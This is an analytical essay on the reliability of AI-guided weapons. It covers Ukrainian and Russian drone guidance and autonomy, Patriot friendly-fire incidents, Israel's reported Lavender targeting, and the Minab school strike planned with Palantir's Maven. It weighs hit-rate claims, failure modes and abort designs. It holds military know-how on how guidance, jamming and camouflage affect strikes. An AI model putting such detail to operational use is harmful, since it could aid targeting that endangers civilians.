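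Estimates of how often pilots hit their targets without guidance vary widely. The Christian Science Monitor cites a Ukrainian official who told Reuters in July 2024 that the rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent for most FPV units, and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official predicted a rate of about 80 per cent with AI. Operators told CSIS that most missions by small, cheap drones succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time and that even highly skilled pilots managed 30 to 50 per cent.

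According to CSIS, guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them sell the guidance modules and the 80 per cent figure was already circulating as a forecast. CSIS also describes the improvement as three to four times, although its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times.

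DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports a similar result for The Fourth Law's module. In preliminary data from one brigade, the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent. These data are closer to a measurement than impressions from interviews are, but the brigade may have better pilots or easier targets than others.

The hit rate also depends on which flights the brigade counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 40 crash on the way, and 48 of the 60 that lock on hit their targets. The unit can truthfully report a hit rate of 80 per cent per lock or 48 per cent per launch. Pilots may also lock on only when they have a clear view, while drones without the module attack in all conditions. To measure the module's effect, a brigade could fit it to a random half of its drones and count every launch. None of the published figures comes from such a trial.

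The figures for the whole army are even less useful for estimating a hit rate. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported that drones flew more than 304,000 missions in November 2025 and destroyed or damaged 81,500 targets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Around 60% of frontline strikes carried out by drones* (2025). That is about 27 targets per 100 missions, but the missions may include reconnaissance and supply flights, and several drones may attack the same target.

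Some soldiers who work with guided drones are much less enthusiastic than the makers. A captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, along with other technicians, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This does not necessarily contradict CSIS, because a good pilot with a clear signal may beat the software even if an average pilot facing a jammer does far worse.

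In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, which describes a trial of guidance systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if its drones hit the vehicle in two out of three attempts. Six companies passed, and the ministry and Brave1 recommended their systems for purchase.

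This trial gives better evidence than the earlier figures because the systems faced the same scenario and the pass mark was published, but three attempts are very few. A system that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and one that hits only 30 per cent of the time still has a 22 per cent chance. A pass therefore does not confirm a hit rate of 80 per cent, although the trial can screen out systems that barely work.

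| Reported result | Who counted | What counted as success | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% without guidance, 70–80% with it (CSIS) | Officers and makers, in interviews | A hit within a "reasonable radius" | Makers sell the modules |
| 20% without, 80% with (DroneXL) | One brigade; preliminary data | A hit, not further defined | The figures advertise the maker's product |
| 30–50% without, 80% predicted with AI (The Christian Science Monitor) | An unnamed Ukrainian official | A strike on the target, not further defined | The government was promoting AI drones |
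| 81,500 targets in a month (Ukrainska Pravda) | The commander-in-chief | A target destroyed or damaged | He was reporting on his own forces |
| Six of seven makers passed (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence) | The ministry and Brave1 | Two hits in up to three attempts | The ministry wants to buy quickly |

The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in 2026. This could mean that the guidance improved or that units launched ten times as many guided drones. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones, so growing use probably accounts for much of the increase.

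### How a lock fails

The simplest systems store a patch of the image and steer towards whatever looks most like it in the next frame. They can lose a vehicle when it drives into a shadow or under trees, because its appearance changes. According to DroneXL, The Fourth Law's gain came from tracking targets through shadows and tree cover instead of only locking onto pixels.

The software may also switch its lock to another object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Breaking Defense reported that an independent analysis the next month suggested Russia had switched off the Lancet's AI guidance.

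Some newer software recognises familiar kinds of object. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his drone's guidance had learned to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects, and could adjust to a car from two or three kilometres away (Hunder). This should help the software keep its lock on a target when the light changes, but it isn't enough to identify which car the pilot meant in a line of similar ones.

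Cheap cameras make it harder for drones to recognise and follow targets. Many FPV drones still use analogue video because it is inexpensive and reliable, although its resolution is poor. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said, according to sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War, that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the software had trouble following moving ones. The September 2026 trial required all seven companies to lock on from at least 500 metres, and six passed, so the technology has improved. Fog, rain, snow and darkness still reduce what ordinary cameras can see, and the ministry's account of the trial does not mention testing in any of these conditions.

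NORDA's demonstration for The New York Times also took place in easy conditions. The drone repeatedly chased a company car along farm tracks, whatever the driver did, but it was daylight, the car was slow and alone, and no branches or power lines were in the way.

Camouflage mainly affects software that has to find the target itself. CSIS writes that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive people, but Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk's account is more persuasive because he sells such drones and would gain from a higher figure.

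### Missing the target and hitting the wrong thing

A hit rate measures how often drones reach the targets their pilots choose, not whether the pilots chose correctly. In 2025 a Ukrainian crew attacked a warehouse near the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team. After jammers stopped two ordinary drones, the crew sent a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, which lost its signal on the way down but still hit the building. According to The New York Times, it was unclear whether the strike harmed any soldiers. The strike would count as a hit even if the Russians had already left or villagers had moved in.

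Counting a strike as a miss can also hide the fact that it hit the wrong target. The Lancet that hit debris would count as a miss, and so would one that turned away from an armoured vehicle and hit a family's car.

Better guidance can increase the number of wrong targets hit even if the software never errs. Suppose pilots pick the wrong vehicle in one of every 25 attacks. Without guidance, 150 of 1,000 drones hit a vehicle, and six of those are the wrong one. With guidance, 750 hit a vehicle, and 30 are the wrong one. The increase disappears if the unit launches only enough drones to destroy as many vehicles as before. The guidance does not check whether the pilot has chosen the right target. During NORDA's demonstration, the screen briefly showed the van the pilot was sitting in as a target he could lock onto.

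Published false-positive rates from Ukraine are rare, but CSIS gives a figure of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres. CSIS does not say what this is a percentage of. If it is the share of alerts that are false, air-defence crews can trust the network. If it is instead the share of harmless sounds that set off an alert, there would be false alarms all day, because the microphones also pick up cars and birds. The consequences are mild in either case, because crews respond to an alert by switching on a radar, which gives them a second source before anyone fires.

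### Drones that choose their own targets

Both armies reportedly have some drones that qualify as autonomous weapons. In May 2025 a Ukrainian expert described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six and detected, classified and selected targets without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of them a day. *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe's overview from September 2026, describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as fully autonomous. If these accounts are right, Transformer's statement that no weapon in use was yet fully autonomous was already out of date in March 2026.

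Much of the evidence comes from wreckage. Recovered V2U drones contained an Nvidia computer, and those from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator, so nobody could steer them or call them off after launch. This does not prove how they chose their targets, because the crew could have loaded a location or a picture of the target for the drone to find. There is similar doubt about Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, which McAuliffe says may have been pre-programmed.

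On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times that the drone crashed into a wall while navigating towards a gas station. According to The Insider, operators had sent the drone to that gas station, and software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks chose the exact target, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building.

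News reports disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe this was the first time Russia had killed people without a human in the loop. McAuliffe calls the drone partly autonomous because people picked the general area. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone's classification depends on whether the target was the gas station, which a human selected, or a tank inside it, which the software selected. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, though International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites physical evidence, including Nvidia computers and missing antennas.

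Operators had sent the drone to attack a gas station in a city, and it missed. The software had not mistaken the student for a propane tank, so better target recognition would not have prevented the deaths. Better obstacle avoidance might have moved the explosion to the tanks.

Ukraine's most prominent example is the Hornet, which attacks supply vehicles far behind the front. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian targets. But Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that an operator controls the Hornet through a Starlink satellite terminal, and that target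 lock takes over if a steep dive breaks the connection. Both descriptions could be accurate if crews use the drone both ways, but the first leaves far more of the choice of target to software.

Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human still decides on every strike. But McAuliffe reports that its former minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said Ukraine used a drone in Crimea that selected targets without contact with a pilot. Ukraine has not mass-produced the drone.

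These long-range drones search for targets along supply routes, where military trucks may share the road with civilian ones. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. McAuliffe says reliable numbers on the use of AI-guided drones are unavailable, and neither side has published how often its self-targeting drones attack the wrong vehicle.

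### Combat as the test

Ukraine's soldiers and drone makers do much of their testing in combat. Companies give new modules to units at the front, which send back reports and footage. Engineers then correct the software, retrain the model and release another version. Fedorov described the policy as scaling up solutions that have "proven effective under combat conditions", according to Defence Industry Europe.

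Use in combat can expose problems that formal requirements have built into equipment. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when forces expected little jamming. The drone used fixed frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it, although it would probably have passed a trial based on the original requirements. CSIS reports that Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to design a drone that could resist jamming.

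Combat testing is also fast. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train its model, then updates all the stations remotely.

But crews notice crashes more easily than wrong targets. The evidence is poorest for the attacks in which guidance matters most, because the jamming that makes guidance necessary can also cut off the drone's video. The crew near Borysivka knew what had happened only because another drone was filming. Makers also have more reason to publicise hits than misses. NORDA's bulletin board, for example, listed Russian guns, trucks, radars and a tank that its modules had struck.

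Frequent updates make the record harder to use. By the summer of 2025 NORDA was on its fifth version, so hits by the first four were only indirect evidence about the fifth. Units now use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets, according to the ministry, and each has its own updates and faults.

The ministry called its September 2026 trial the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario and clear criteria. By the end of 2025, NORDA alone had already supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules. The army was losing most of its drones to jamming, and more people would have died if it had waited for the trial. But the ministry could also have tested whether drones hit the wrong target without making the trial much longer. Seven companies had up to three attempts each, so there were at most 21 attacks. In some of these, the testers could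 have parked a civilian van near the armoured vehicle and recorded which vehicle the drone hit.

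## Investigations of strikes on wrong targets

Units in combat count their hits more carefully than their mistakes. Investigators of a single disaster, however, start from a known mistake and trace it back through the software, its users and the checks in between. They have done this, with varying success, for American Patriot missiles in Iraq, Israeli targeting software in Gaza and an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Military boards published findings on the Patriots. Most public information about the other two cases comes from anonymous sources.

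### A British jet and a one-minute decision

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed the battery's crew a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The battery queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a radio that replies with a code if the aircraft is friendly, but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both British airmen.

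The computer had followed its rules, which were broad enough to fit a jet beginning its descent. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

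The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, it would have been heading for their own radar, and waiting would have been dangerous.

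Several other checks failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had passed a test before the engines started but then developed a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not query the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have the codes loaded, possibly because its communications equipment had not yet arrived. If the Tornado's IFF had lost all power, it presumably could not have answered that query either. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriots.

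US Central Command, which oversees American operations in the Middle East, blamed the IFF failure for the misidentification. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among the causes. Counting the rules as a cause is more useful for preventing another accident, because IFF equipment will sometimes fail. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in the war, and that the problem had already appeared in many training exercises.

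### A stand-by order that failed as a pause

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the war, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units switched their launchers to stand-by but left the computers in automatic mode. The computer could then choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

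On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

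If Hawley is right, the stand-by order had a serious design fault, because the action that ended the pause also fired the weapon. An officer who wanted to get ready without firing had to remember, within seconds, which mode the subordinate batteries were in. If the computers had been switched to semi-automatic mode, a person would have had to make a separate decision to fire, but it would have been harder to stop real ballistic missiles in time.

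Central Command's account differs from Hawley's, in which nobody intended to fire at that moment. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary in which one battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. Each report made the others involved more confident until they were convinced of a threat, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

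Unlike Central Command's summary, Hawley's account explains how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, but he published it 14 years after the event. Parts of both could be true. If the same interference misled both batteries, their reports seemed to confirm each other independently but had a single cause.

The accounts also differ about blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not aborted the missile in flight, while Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The command may have rejected the board's advice. Hawley thought a reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

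Hawley warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode, but the Army still reduced the crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2003 incidents, it added oversight of decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

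### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call reported that the Israeli army used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, Progressive Hub's republication of the article, describes the sources as six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but its coverage is not fully independent confirmation because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

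Lavender is a decision-support system that the army reportedly combines with others. Common Dreams describes the Gospel, also called Habsora, which marks buildings instead of people. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* also describes Where's Daddy?, which monitors people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families. If Lavender marks the wrong person, the resulting strike can therefore kill that person's relatives as well.

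The Lavender program identified 37,000 potential targets and had a known error rate of 10 per cent, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. According to the original article, quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave sweeping approval early in the war for officers to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

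The 10 per cent error rate probably means that a tenth of the people Lavender marked were marked wrongly. If it had wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's roughly one million adults, the list would have had at least 100,000 names, but it had 37,000. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among them. The rate also depends on what the officers counted as an error, since Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

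Careful review of the intelligence was the check most likely to catch these mistakes. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes per name, 50 officers would have needed about a month. That is a lot of work, but feasible for an army willing to strike more slowly.

The army disputes the account. It confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's short digest of the coverage, *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*. Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

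Part of this disagreement is about wording. The army's description could be literally true even if an officer approves a name after 20 seconds, because a human has still made the decision and the program has only advised. The factual dispute is about how long officers took and what they looked at. Records of the reviews could settle it, but the army has not published any. The six officers described a routine rather than a particular strike, so outsiders cannot retrace a single death in Gaza as the British inquiry did for the Tornado.

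### The strike on Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds. Saturday is the start of the Iranian working week. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images showed at least six precise strikes inside the base and a seventh on the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*. Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* reports that the school was hit twice, 40 minutes apart. If so, someone might have learned of the first hit in time to call off the second.

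The missiles apparently flew where their crews had sent them. People briefed on a preliminary military investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. In September, Bloomberg published a much fuller account from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described an accumulation of small errors and missed opportunities. That account appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*.

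### An entry that had once been right

In 2013 the school building and the base were part of the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

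Analysts may well have been right about the site when they first listed it as a possible target. According to a former senior defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, analysts enter possible targets years in advance under several layers of oversight, but may not review an entry again until someone considers a strike. Each target has a number, and military agencies and commands are responsible for updating the intelligence filed under it. Dividing the work this way makes it easier for a site that draws little attention to go unchecked for a decade.

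One American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, so they did not reach the people who built the target list. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report in which a source says a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes. The two accounts may describe the same event, with the analyst using that tool. In either case, the military had information that could have saved the school, and a link between two databases might have been enough to get it to the people who built the target list.

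### Warnings to check again

Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN that the Pentagon's main target-development platform also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to CNN's report as carried by KEYT, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

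The alerts about stale data showed that another check was needed, but not that the building was a school. If hundreds of old records carried similar alerts, a commander could not have used them to tell which target was the most doubtful. That would still be a reason to check the old records or postpone the strikes.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the targets. Much of the intelligence was more than ten years old. Aydogan writes that analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. This order makes sense when time is short, because a missile launcher can move overnight, but a strike on a fixed building can wait a day for a new picture. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military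 before it could respond, yet it is hard to see what they would have lost by leaving one building at the edge of a base until the second day.

### Reliance on Maven

Central Command planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs, including satellite imagery and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike in a single program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven can also suggest targets and help to rank them, and that it uses language models such as Claude to scan and summarise documents. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts, but much of the work took minutes with Maven.

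The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

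The staff therefore relied on the software for a check that its maker says it had not agreed to provide. This differs from accepting a wrong label, because no account suggests that Maven misidentified an image of the school as barracks. It is closer to an error of omission, which the experiment with West Point cadets could not measure. Testers could have revealed the misunderstanding in an operational test by putting a few outdated records into a practice list and checking whether the staff or the software caught them.

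After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The additions suggest that the Pentagon could have asked for this check before the war, but they do not prove that the earlier version was faulty, since software can meet its contract and still lack a useful feature.

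### The civilian-protection team

After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map the civilians around a target and look for less dangerous ways to attack it. These teams might also have asked what the building was. About 200 people once did this work, including roughly 30 at a dedicated centre, according to ProPublica figures reported by Straight Arrow News.

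Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts told Bloomberg that headcount across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts, according to ProPublica.

No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations, so restoring the nine lost posts alone would not have been enough. The review had become routine in recent years but was not mandatory, so the Pentagon could stop doing it without a waiver.

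Nobody knows whether the team would have saved the school. One or two people could not have studied more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and even ten would have had to choose which ones to study. But a team that maps civilian sites might have looked for schools near a base, and Albergotti reports that a simple internet search could have found this one. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

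### People or software

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to record it. In their account, the compound was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose long in advance, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

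This account is convincing on how the false label survived but less convincing as a defence of the whole targeting process, and it appeared months before officials involved in the investigation described the reliance on Maven. Those officials said that overreliance on AI, together with haste, old data and staff cuts, had helped the error get through, but they did not say that AI had created it. The two accounts are compatible. People made and kept the wrong record, and software then helped them turn records into strikes faster than they could check them.

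Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. Software that compared images could have flagged a new wall, but armies also build walls inside their own bases, so someone would still have had to find out what the wall was for. The argument is strongest for searching public information, which computers can do quickly for a thousand sites. Central Command would have had to set up that search and make someone responsible for its results.

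### Official findings and anonymous accounts

The Pentagon has said little on the record beyond confirming that it is investigating. The accounts of the stale record, the ignored alerts and the misplaced trust in Maven come only from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen such people for an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, and it too reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. Bloomberg drew on more than two dozen people in addition to the officials from the investigation.

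Their agreement that outdated data caused the strike is strong evidence, especially because satellite images independently show how the site changed. The evidence about Maven is weaker because it comes mainly from one group of officials. Anonymous sources can also have reasons to shift blame. Intelligence analysts might prefer to blame hurried commanders, who might prefer to blame a database. People who lost their jobs in the civilian-protection teams have an obvious interest in showing that the cuts led to deaths.

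Some official statements conflict with the other evidence. President Trump suggested at first that Iran was responsible, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Yeniçağ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base. But the satellite images show the school on a separate site with its own walls and entrance.

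The most detailed published finding comes from the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

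The mission said that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Kayhan, a hardline Iranian daily, quotes it as finding that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. The strike could therefore still be unlawful even if they were honestly mistaken about the building. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) explains that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. If commanders received alerts to check again and had time to do so, it is difficult to argue that they met that duty. The White House replied by attacking the record of the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that the United States does not target civilians.

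The number of deaths is also uncertain.

| Source of the count | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times | At least 175 | No figure |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Bloomberg's account in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The meaning of the figure 168 may have changed as news outlets repeated it. State media gave it as the number of children, in addition to 14 teachers, but Kayhan gives it as the total, including about 120 pupils. Kayhan's version would bring the Iranian count much closer to Amnesty's. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to the names and ages on body bags and coffins, which supports the lists but does not establish a total.

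The Pentagon's full report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. The investigation began in March under a general from outside Central Command, who sent findings to the command in April, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. A defence official told CNN that it was delayed by the need to look further into mistakes that went back years.

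By early July, military leaders had also not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Central Command let only a few officers see what the investigators had learned, although commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. This kept other officers from using the findings to check their own target lists for similar errors.

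### From one error to an error rate

Investigations like these can show how an error happened. The Patriot boards found rules that were too broad, and the officials who investigated Minab found a note that never reached the right database. Engineers and commanders can fix such faults without knowing how common they are.

Analysts cannot calculate an error rate from investigations of disasters alone, because these cover only cases in which something went wrong. The Patriot record is unusually complete, but even there the rate depends on the denominator. Patriot units fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. The coalition made 41,000 flights, so Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights.

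One school hit in Minab among 1,000 targets does not establish an error rate of 0.1 per cent, because other mistakes may have gone unnoticed. The school became known because so many children died there. If another missile hit a former barracks that a family had turned into a workshop, the Pentagon might still list the building as military. The 10 per cent figure for Lavender is meant to be an error rate, but it comes from anonymous officers, and the army has published no test that would confirm it.

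Investigators would need to check a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, to find out how often such errors happen. The Minab strike alone cannot show whether planners choose wrong targets more or less often with Maven than without it.

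## How engagements, systems and programmes are paused

American forces kept striking Iran while investigators worked out why missiles had hit the school in Minab. A short pause would have let officers check the other old entries on their target lists, but there is no public sign that anyone ordered one. Crews have several ways to stop a single attack, and armed forces can ground aircraft within days of a crash. They have far fewer ways to pause faulty software that many units use at once.

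### Breaking off an attack

An operator can call off an attack only if the weapon can still receive a command and has time to respond. After dropping a laser-guided bomb, an aircraft's crew can steer it into an empty field by moving the laser. Operators of the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, can call off its attack and choose another target. Patriot crews could also abort a missile in flight, but did not do so on the night they shot down the Navy F/A-18.

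An army can set a drone to break off when a timer runs out or when it reaches a boundary on its map, and both limits work without a communications link. They give the drone fewer chances to attack a civilian vehicle, but they don't make it better at telling civilian vehicles from military ones. On an evenly busy road, a drone that searches for ten minutes sees about a sixth as many civilian vehicles as one that searches for an hour.

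International law already sets time limits for one weapon that attacks without an operator's decision. Under a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that forces scatter from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup mechanism, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Testers can check figures like these, but the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires autonomous weapons to respect limits of time and area, gives no figure for how reliably they must do so.

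Neither the Pentagon nor Ukraine's defence ministry appears to publish how often operators call off attacks, or how often the abort command arrives too late. Without those numbers, it is hard to say how much protection the abort button gives.

### When jamming cuts the link

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon will do when it loses contact with its operator.

| Response to a lost link | Benefit | Cost | What an enemy gains by jamming |
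|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the launch point | The crew may recover the drone | An armed drone flies back over friendly troops | The target survives, and the drone may lead the enemy to its crew |
| Circle and wait | The link may recover | The battery runs down | Time to move, or to shoot the drone down |
| Crash or self-destruct | No attack without supervision | The drone is lost, and debris falls on whatever is below | One drone fewer, for the price of some radio noise |
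| Continue to the target the operator selected | The attack can still succeed | Nobody can call it off if a civilian arrives | Little |
| Search for a target alone | The drone needs no link at all | Software chooses with nobody watching | Little, unless the enemy has good decoys |

If drones stop whenever they lose contact, a cheap jammer protects everything around it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, calls this the strongest operational case for autonomy. It adds that jamming is also an argument against autonomy, because it cuts off the person who could have stopped a mistake.

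Suppose jammers cut off 60 of 100 drones, and operators would normally abort one attack in 20 because a civilian has appeared. If the drones stop when they lose contact, 40 attacks remain, all supervised. If they carry on, the army gains 57 attacks that operators would have allowed and three that they would have stopped. A commander facing a column of tanks might accept that trade-off, but it is much harder to justify on a road that farmers use.

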